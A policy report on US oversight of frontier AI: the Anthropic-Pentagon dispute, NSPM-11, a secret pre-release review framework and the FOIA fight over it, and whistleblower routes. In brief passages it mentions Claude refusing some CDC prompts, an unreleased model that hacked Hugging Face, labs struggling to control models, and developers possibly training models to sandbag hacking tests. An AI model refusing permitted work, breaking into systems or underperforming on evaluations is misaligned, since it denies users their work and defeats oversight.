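A handful of companies build the most capable models, and a defence ministry that wanted to build one as good would have to compete with them for chips and researchers. American policy is therefore to buy models. NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, tells agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI, and lets them build their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. It also gave them 120 days to speed up purchasing, so that national security staff get models as good as the public's.

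The government's dependence on its suppliers gives them some leverage, which the administration wants to reduce. The memorandum says earlier governments fostered "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and tells agencies to buy from several, which makes it easier to replace a supplier that refuses a request.

### What the supplier can see and stop

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the best public account of a supplier's control. Lin heard one of Anthropic's two cases, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Many of the technical details in her order come from an Anthropic executive's declaration, which the government did not rebut.

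Anthropic's usage terms for the Pentagon already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which AI picks targets and attacks them without a human decision. But Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms and could not read the Pentagon's prompts. A contract term does little unless someone discovers the breach, and here only the Pentagon and its contractors could do so.

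Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, also has weaker technical safeguards. The public version has software that looks for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. The equivalent software on Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The scores might help an inspector general reconstruct a misuse later, if the agency kept them and the inspector knew to ask for them.

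Restrictions trained into a model last longer, because they stay with it wherever it is used. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

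Training is a crude way to enforce a rule about what a model is used for, because the model may not have the information needed to apply the rule. A model asked to match names with phone records may not have the information to tell whether the names belong to Americans. If it ranks possible targets, it may have no information about whether a person will check the list. The supplier also can't retrain a copy it has already delivered. It has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving.

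A supplier could also rely on employees with security clearances to notice forbidden uses. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, so it could support classified projects. But employees with clearances can see only the information they need for their work, and Anthropic's role on Pentagon systems was limited to providing the model and responding to feedback. An employee who discovered a forbidden use could not freely describe it to colleagues without clearances, who might include the people deciding whether to renew the contract.

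Finally, a supplier can stop providing its model. It can close a customer's account on a public product, but Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not shut down a model already running on Pentagon systems. Anthropic could only withhold the next version. Withholding it matters more as the old version becomes outdated, but the Pentagon can switch to a competitor in the meantime, and has moved most of its classified work on Claude to other companies.

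These limits make it plausible that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still did not know in June whether Claude had played any part in the Minab school strike, though an executive might have other reasons for saying little about a military operation. According to The Next Web, Amodei also said that a human makes the final decision. He must have based that assurance on what he knew of the Pentagon's rules, since Anthropic could not observe whether anyone followed them.

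A supplier in that position has to ask how its model is being used. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the Maduro raid, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use, but the Pentagon still cited the question as a reason to distrust the company.

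### From negotiation to blacklisting

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon was planning to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

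On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts include "any lawful use" language. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, meaning a possible source of sabotage or interference in government systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

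Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. The strike on Minab took place a day later.

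Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, under two separate laws, and Anthropic received the notice on 4 March. That same day, Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with the company and had written the assessment of its risks, emailed Anthropic. He had just read its latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. Lin suspended the government's measures in her case on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court reasoned that Anthropic faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", while a suspension would have had judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war.

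### Is a supplier's power a security risk?

The government mainly argued that Anthropic's influence over Claude was itself a danger. In his assessment, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation. He repeated the warning to Lin's court on 17 March, but a week later, after Anthropic gave evidence that it had no access to delivered models, he discussed only the risk from future versions.

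The government's revised argument is better. A supplier could train its own moral and political judgements into the next version of a model without telling the customer. Testers can try only a sample of situations, so they might miss behaviour that appears only in rare ones. But every supplier poses this risk, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left it arguing that it could not trust Anthropic in particular.

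Lin rejected that argument on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it and had denied the company a fair hearing beforehand. The 2010 law at issue concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that a company which openly insists on its terms is not an adversary. Hegseth also had to consider milder measures and explain to congressional committees why they would not work. He sent the committees six identical notices without that explanation, so they had little basis for questioning his decision.

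The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, under a broader law from 2018. That law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its use. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, even without a bad motive. Anthropic argued that it has no kill switch. The majority replied, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". The military will need new versions, and Anthropic decides how to train them.

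The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But it disagreed with her about the motive, finding that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation. It also took seriously what it called the "deeply sobering prospect" of over-restricted models shutting down and causing operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

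Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the 2018 law as aimed at deliberate, deceptive subversion. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, similarly objects that the majority's reading could apply to almost any company that trains limits into its models, giving the secretary wide discretion over which of them to exclude.

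The government's behaviour also casts doubt on how dangerous it thought Anthropic was. The National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in April, according to news reports that Lin cited. An agency might reasonably accept risks in cybersecurity work that it would not accept in combat, but the government gave Lin no evidence to explain the difference.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them, but it cannot forbid contractors from doing all business with Anthropic. On 13 October the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,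 expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December whether to rehear the case.

### NSPM-11's rule for suppliers

While the cases were pending, President Trump turned the Pentagon's concern into a general rule. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

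The rule concerns what a supplier is able to do, so a company with a kill switch would risk violating it even if it never used the switch. The wording doesn't make clear whether the government's approval would excuse only modifications or also disabling a system. It is also unclear whether a supplier can "prevent use of" a model if the model refuses a task because of its training. If so, the rule would threaten the safety training in every commercial model, so agencies will probably read it more narrowly.

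There are good reasons for such a rule. An army cannot rely on equipment that the seller, or an enemy who broke into the seller's network, might switch off. Even a well-meant update can break something at a bad moment. But a supplier that discovered a dangerous fault after delivery would need permission to fix it, and the published memorandum sets out no procedure for granting it quickly.

As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may make exceptions for up to a year at a time if they report them to two White House advisers. The White House did not require them to tell Congress, so a committee might not learn that the military was relying on a supplier the rule would otherwise exclude.

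### Who should set the limits?

The main objection to suppliers' limits is that they are undemocratic. Nobody elected Amodei, and a company that can forbid surveillance today could refuse tomorrow to help defend an ally its owners dislike. The appeals majority argued in constitutional terms that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier that takes the work and "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

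Michael gave the court an example of how such control might work. He said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, it was a bad proposal. An officer facing an incoming attack should not have to wait for a company to answer the phone, and the company would know less about the situation than the officer.

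Anthropic's position is stronger where it concerns what its product can safely do. An aircraft maker can state how much weight a wing will bear without claiming authority over how the air force operates, and Amodei's warning that Claude was not ready for autonomous weapons was a similar claim about engineering. A group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The ban on mass surveillance was also partly technical, because Anthropic feared that Claude might collect more about Americans than its users intended. But the ban also reflected a judgement that existing law permits too much, and a legislature is better placed than a company to make that judgement.

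This does not mean the Pentagon should decide alone. In classified work, the executive's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, and outsiders seldom see their reasoning, so allowing "all lawful uses" defers less to elected lawmakers than it seems to. Congress could limit autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance by statute, and those limits would bind every agency, whichever model it bought.

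Until Congress does so, there is a case for letting a supplier state its limits openly and refuse work that exceeds them, while the government remains free to buy elsewhere. Hidden restrictions are harder to defend, because a commander could not plan for them. But open refusal can be expensive. Anthropic says the designation has lost it billions of dollars in business, and a smaller company might not survive a similar loss. A refusal also may not prevent the use. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised these concerns.

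## What can courts and information requests force into the open?

Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon made the government produce its written reasons for blacklisting the company, a record that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called "slim". Anthropic could sue because it had lost business because of the blacklisting. People affected by a secret AI system rarely know enough to sue. But anyone can file a Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) request, and can ask a judge to order disclosure if an agency refuses. The agency may still withhold records covered by one of the Act's nine exemptions. In October 2026 the government used four of them to withhold every page it had found about its framework for testing frontier models.

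### Who can sue over a secret programme?

To sue in federal court, a person must have standing, which means they have suffered, or are about to suffer, a concrete personal harm that the defendant caused and the court could remedy. The leading case on secret programmes is *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had challenged a 2008 law that let the government intercept foreigners' communications without individual warrants. They often spoke with people abroad who were likely targets, and some had begun flying to meetings to avoid using the phone. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that they could not sue because they could not show that the government had intercepted their messages or was certain to do so soon. Their travel costs did not give them standing, since they had chosen to spend the money.

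This rule is hard on people harmed by secret AI. If software keeps selecting a traveller for extra searches, the traveller knows about the searches but not the software. ChatGPT users who claim that the chatbot harmed them can at least produce their conversations.

The state secrets privilege may still keep evidence from a plaintiff who has standing. In 1948 an American B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment. The widows of three civilian engineers sued, and the Air Force refused to hand over its accident report. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. It held that the head of the department must claim the privilege personally, and that a judge should accept the claim if there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets. One engineer's daughter found the declassified report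 in 2000. It described maintenance failures and revealed little about the equipment, but an appeals court declined in 2005 to reopen the case. A report on an AI-assisted strike could likewise contain both technical secrets and evidence of ordinary negligence.

The two rules can also work together. After Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance in 2013, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had much better evidence of monitoring than the plaintiffs in *Clapper*. A federal appeals court still dismissed its case in 2021, because the government could not defend itself without revealing state secrets.

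### The June order and the August framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered". A developer that joins the framework gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive it, and helps the government choose those partners. The order says that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing.

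Ten days later the Commerce Department showed it could take a model off the market anyway. On the afternoon of 12 June it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees, from its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled both models for everyone.

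The department acted under export control law, which restricts the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. It had never before used this law to control access to an AI model. Just Security explains that the law lets the department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Officials have fairly often sent such "is-informed" letters to firms selling chip technology to China. The government did not publish its letter to Anthropic. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but restricted foreigners from every country. The letter also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology, which fits better. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

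One customer did have standing to challenge the order. Legion LegalTech, a small company that makes software for litigators, lost access to Fable 5 in the middle of development. Its chief executive describes what followed in a sworn statement (Rothrock, *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*, 2026). Legion sued on 23 June, the government withdrew the order a week later, and Legion dropped its case. No judge ruled on whether the order was lawful, and the government never disclosed its criteria for suspending or restoring the models. While the order was in force, the government let an unnamed group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and Legion still does not know why it was not included.

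Around the same time, OpenAI agreed, at the government's request, to limit its newest models to partners the government had vetted. The framework followed at the start of August. In *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an unnamed White House official told Axios that the framework was complete but would not describe its contents. The official did not claim that the framework was classified, only that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

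Most of what is known about the framework comes from people who attended White House briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the review, a company must limit employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who uses it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Companies invited to see the final version could not photograph or scan it, Axios reported in September, so they relied largely on memory. The final version had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents caused by unreleased models, although an unreleased OpenAI model had hacked Hugging Face weeks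 before.

### How the request proceeded

A FOIA requester describes the records in writing to the agency that holds them, which then has 20 working days to say whether it will comply. A requester who disagrees with the answer can appeal within the agency and then sue, and one who gets no answer in time can sue without appealing first. Being refused a record is enough to give the requester standing. FOIA covers only federal agencies, so nobody can use it to obtain a company's own files on an in-house model unless an agency has a copy.

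Agencies often miss the deadline. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 financial year, and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to answer even simple ones. Rothrock sent several agencies requests about the export controls in June. He waited 58 days for the first reply, in which the agency refused to speed up his request.

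Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, filed its requests on 7 August with the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. It asked for the text of the framework, the names of the participants and the legal authority for the programme, but not for the classified tests. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the government launched in July to help companies find and repair software flaws.

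Protect Democracy requested expedited processing, which the Act gives to organisations that mainly inform the public and can show an urgent need to do so. Agencies must decide within ten days whether to grant it. The cyber director's office replied that it had limited resources and would need more than 20 days. The Treasury and the Commerce bureau did not reply, and the science office wanted the request delivered another way. The group sued all four on 1 September.

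Protect Democracy's main argument for speed was that the records would soon lose their value, because new models were already passing through the review and Congress was about to decide whether to renew a law on which GOLD EAGLE depends. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) lists cases in which judges accepted similar arguments. For example, judges ordered the rapid release of records on warrantless wiretapping while Congress was holding hearings, and of records on Ukraine during President Trump's first impeachment. Such orders are uncommon. The two sides here reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request.

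The agencies answered on 30 October, twelve weeks after the original request. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which summarises their letter, reports that they found 30 records totalling 60 pages and would release none of them, even in part. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also draws on the letter and notes that the agencies refused despite the September agreement.

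The letter came with a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the agency's reason for withholding it. The name comes from *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a 1973 case in which an appeals court recognised that requesters cannot argue effectively about documents they have never seen. Protect Democracy had requested an index in August in its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), along with an estimate of how much of each partly exempt document was exempt.

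| Withheld records | Length | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 pages | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 pages | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model, dated 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 pages | 1, 3 and 4 |

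The earliest message in the index is from 25 June, so the government was approving partners five weeks before it had finished the framework. The index lists no record described as the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, which could mean that nobody wrote them down or that the agencies' search missed them.

### The exemptions, one by one

Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified. The agencies argued that releasing the framework "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". That is hard to reconcile with the official's remarks in August, or with the executive order, which classifies the tests and the threshold for covered models but not the framework. Perhaps the final text includes the classified threshold, or somebody classified the document after Protect Democracy asked for it. The government's classification rules allow this if a senior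 official takes personal responsibility, but forbid classifying anything to hide a violation of the law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. Judges usually defer to agencies about the danger of disclosure, so Protect Democracy will probably find this exemption the hardest to overcome.

Even when an exemption is valid, an agency must release the rest of the document unless the exempt and non-exempt parts are "inextricably intertwined," as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in another FOIA case. If the framework does contain ordinary rules about access logs and confidentiality, the agencies should be able to black out a threshold and release those rules.

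Exemption 3 applies when another statute requires secrecy. Agencies often claim it alongside Exemption 1. The Department of Justice's *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. ODNI* (2025) summarises a case in which an intelligence office cited a law protecting intelligence sources and methods, and the judge found that both exemptions raised the same basic question. In the framework case, the agencies instead cite the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which keeps secret the technical warnings and defences that companies share with the government. That claim looks weak for the framework itself, because the government wrote it and showed it to companies. The Act also gives companies the legal protection that GOLD EAGLE depends on, and Congress had to decide whether to renew the Act.

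Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that someone outside the government supplied. The agencies say the lists of trusted partners came from confidential customer lists that AI companies submitted for national security purposes. Companies normally keep such lists private, so this is a reasonable argument for withholding the customers' names. It is a weaker reason to hide the government's part in choosing among them. For instance, a message might show that officials removed some names from a company's list, and those decisions did not come from the company.

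Exemption 5 protects internal government documents that would be privileged in a lawsuit, including legal advice and discussions that precede a decision. The draft executive order fits this description well because it contains an exchange about legal authority between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. In an unrelated case, *Govt. Motion for Summary Judgment Memo. of Law* (2026) defended withholding an entire legal memorandum under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5. But the draft is the only record the agencies identified on the legal basis of the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The signed order cites no specific statute, so the public still does not know which law, if any, the government relies on.

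Exemption 5 fits the framework less well, because the framework is a finished policy that the government has shown to outsiders. The agencies also claim the presidential communications privilege, which can cover final documents but has limits. In 2013 a federal judge ordered the release of a presidential directive on foreign aid that the government had distributed widely as policy. The judge reasoned that officials should not govern by secret law.

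As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on the agencies' claims. FOIA allows a judge to read the framework's seven pages in private, which could settle many of the arguments about it.

Information requests about military AI sometimes succeed. The Intercept sued under FOIA and obtained the Pentagon's specification for a tool that rarely refuses. Another suit is now testing how much such requests can reveal. Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership's Records* (2026) announced a case on behalf of The War Horse, a nonprofit news organisation that wants to know how senior military officials use generative AI.

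### Neither confirm nor deny

The requesters in these cases knew roughly what to ask for, and the agencies acknowledged having at least some of the records. An agency can also refuse to say whether records exist. Lawyers call this a Glomar response after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine while pretending to mine the sea floor. The journalist Harriet Phillippi asked for records of the CIA's attempts to keep the story out of the press. In 1976 an appeals court held that the CIA could refuse to confirm or deny that it had any, if it publicly justified the refusal as fully as it could.

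There is good reason for the rule, because if an agency said "no records" whenever it had no programme and refused to answer only when it had one, every refusal would reveal a programme. But a Glomar response also means no Vaughn index, so the requester doesn't even get dates and page counts. The government could not plausibly have given a Glomar response about the framework after announcing that it was finished. An intelligence agency could give one about an AI system it has never acknowledged, so FOIA works best on Pozen's shallow secrets.

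### Why keep the framework secret?

The government has said little beyond the exemptions it claims. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported in August that the White House did not respond when asked for its reasons, though officials had told companies they would promote the framework at a public event. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* reported that, after the lawsuit, the White House argued that parts of the evaluation legitimately needed to be secret.

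Some parts clearly need to stay secret. A developer that knew the exact hacking tests could train a model to do badly on them, and a foreign government could learn which attacks American officials most fear. The trusted partners also have a case for anonymity. Rothrock cites reports that about 100 organisations get early access to covered models, and hackers could use a published list to decide where to look for a powerful model that most of the world cannot yet use. Companies may also be more candid with the government if they know competitors will not read what they submit.

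These arguments justify keeping the tests, the partners' names and the companies' submissions secret, but they are much weaker grounds for hiding how long a review can last or how a company applies to become a partner. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" (Fortune, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). More than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy favours the largest laboratories (Stan, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026). Officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the briefings. Semafor reported that people in the industry worried that companies which had not been briefed would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about, which would undermine the framework's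 own aims.

Rothrock takes no position on what the rules should be, but says that a business can plan around strict rules if it can read them. He has to decide whether to move some of his few engineers to building backup systems in case the government suspends another model. His developers are in Canada, so he also wants to know whether a future order might again exclude every foreigner. He says he cannot tell a neutral security judgement from favouritism from the outside.

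### Who tests the models?

If the rules stay secret, the public has to trust the people who apply them. The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026).

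Executive agencies normally coordinate with the White House, and an informal reporting line does not prove that anyone has changed a test result. But outsiders have less and less to check the results against. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, cites a report that, a few days after the June order, the administration told the centre, then apparently known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to stop publishing its model assessments. Earlier agreements gave the Commerce Department's standards institute access to new Anthropic and OpenAI models, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

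Executive Order 14409 also gives the main decision to the NSA, an intelligence agency, and only a consulting role to the Commerce Department. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants to give oversight to a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned" (quoted in Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). A civilian agency is easier to question, but it would probably still need the NSA's help because the NSA knows more about hacking.

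### Public thresholds, classified tests

De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that reviewing powerful models before their release is reasonable and that some of the tests should stay classified, but she proposes making the rest of the process public. The government would say which abilities trigger a review, set a maximum length for it and let the developer release the model if time runs out. Every review would end in one of a few defined outcomes, from approval to restriction, with written reasons and a right of appeal. The government would publish yearly figures on how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided, and it would promptly notify the public of any restriction.

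Her precedent is export control law. For decades the government has published technical thresholds for controlled goods, such as processor speed for computers and key length for encryption, while keeping its assessment methods classified. One long-standing threshold for common kinds of encryption is a 56-bit key. A manufacturer can count the bits and know whether the rules apply without learning how well the NSA can break the code. The criteria for classifying risk in the EU's AI Act are also public, and Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts them with the secret American threshold.

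The comparison is imperfect, because a key's designer chooses its fixed length, whereas a developer may not know how well a model can hack until someone tests it. De Mooy suggests using a public measure, such as the computing power used in training, as an initial screen. If the threshold were 10²⁶ calculations, for example, a developer planning a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ would know in advance that it faced a review. The public might learn later that the review had lasted 24 days and that the government had approved the model with conditions. Neither the developer nor the public would find out which hacking tasks the NSA had set.

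De Mooy acknowledges that computing power is a crude guide to danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less of it, and a little further training can give a finished model new abilities without taking it over the computing threshold. She would therefore add tests for dangerous abilities and for significant changes after the initial training, and let officials update the criteria. Publishing outcomes also carries some risk, because thieves learn that a model is worth stealing when it is declared too dangerous to release. A short delay before publication would give the developer time to tighten its security.

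Published rules need some consequence when officials ignore them. De Mooy would require reviewers who failed to report on time to notify an inspector general or Congress, and would end the programme after repeated failures unless Congress renewed it. She relies on export control law as a precedent, but its published thresholds gave Anthropic and its customers no warning that the Commerce Department was about to restrict Fable 5. The department imposed the restriction in a private letter, and could do the same to a model that had passed every published test.

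## How would outsiders find out about an undeclared AI project?

Outsiders would have to learn of an undeclared AI project from someone who works on it, or notice the chips, electricity and buildings it uses. They can't file an information request about a project they have never heard of. Insiders can reveal the most, but they risk their jobs and sometimes prison. The physical signs are hard to hide if the project is very large, and much easier to hide if it is small or scattered. Even if outsiders find the computers, they may not be able to tell what they are being used for.

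### What a company employee may report

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, lets some employees report that a developer has broken the act, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. They may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to forbid it, and an employee who sues successfully can recover legal fees. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company and update them monthly on the response.

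The act protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes safety testers but may exclude engineers who train models or install chips, even though they might be the first to notice a training run that isn't in any official plan. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees, but mainly when they report a breach of the law, and keeping a model secret is often legal. Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protection in New York's RAISE Act as first signed in December 2025, but the state's older labour law protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

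A 2016 federal law protects anyone from liability under trade secret law if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of the law. An employee could therefore give a regulator technical evidence, such as the log of a hidden training run, if hiding the run seemed illegal.

Congress does not appear to have passed a law specifically for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who warn a regulator, Congress or their own managers about a substantial danger from AI, even if nobody has broken a law. Someone fired for speaking up could win the job back with double back pay, and an employment contract could not remove these rights.

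### What departing employees have said

Two people who left leading AI companies in autumn 2026 went straight to the public. One was Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a model. He resigned on 8 September after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said their safety work was inadequate for the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop this kind of AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger, putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

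David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company after three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him arguing that OpenAI's habit of releasing products and then fixing what goes wrong "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted safeguards closer to those of the nuclear industry, according to the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

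Both men offered judgements, and neither appears to have revealed a model, test result or incident that his employer had hidden. Robinson's example, the Hugging Face break-in, was already public. A regulator would learn from their statements which companies to question, but not which systems to ask about.

Even criticizing OpenAI used to be riskier for former employees. Until May 2024, the company asked departing employees to sign lifelong promises not to disparage it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it.

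Employees who pass information to outsiders can still lose their jobs. Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI parted ways with three researchers who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the three worked on safety and allegedly gave the information to an outside AI safety organisation. SB 53 does not list such organisations among those an employee may tell, so it would probably not have protected the researchers even if the information concerned a catastrophic risk.

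A company needs to enforce its confidentiality rules because they also help protect model weights from theft. But outsiders who don't know what the three researchers shared cannot judge whether OpenAI was keeping dangerous information secret or trying to avoid embarrassment.

More than two dozen people spoke anonymously to Axios for its November report. They disclosed more than Coxon or Robinson had, saying that both companies held models their staff had struggled to control. But because the sources were unnamed, readers had to trust them without knowing how close any of them had been to the tests.

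### What someone with a security clearance may report

An employee of an intelligence agency has a narrower route for reporting a project. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets employees and contractors take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general. An urgent concern can be a serious problem, an abuse or a breach of the law in an intelligence activity that involves classified information. Disagreements about policy don't count, so an analyst who thought a lawful AI project was too risky might not qualify.

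The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not pass the complaint on, the employee can approach the committees directly, but must first give notice and follow the agency's instructions on how to do so securely.

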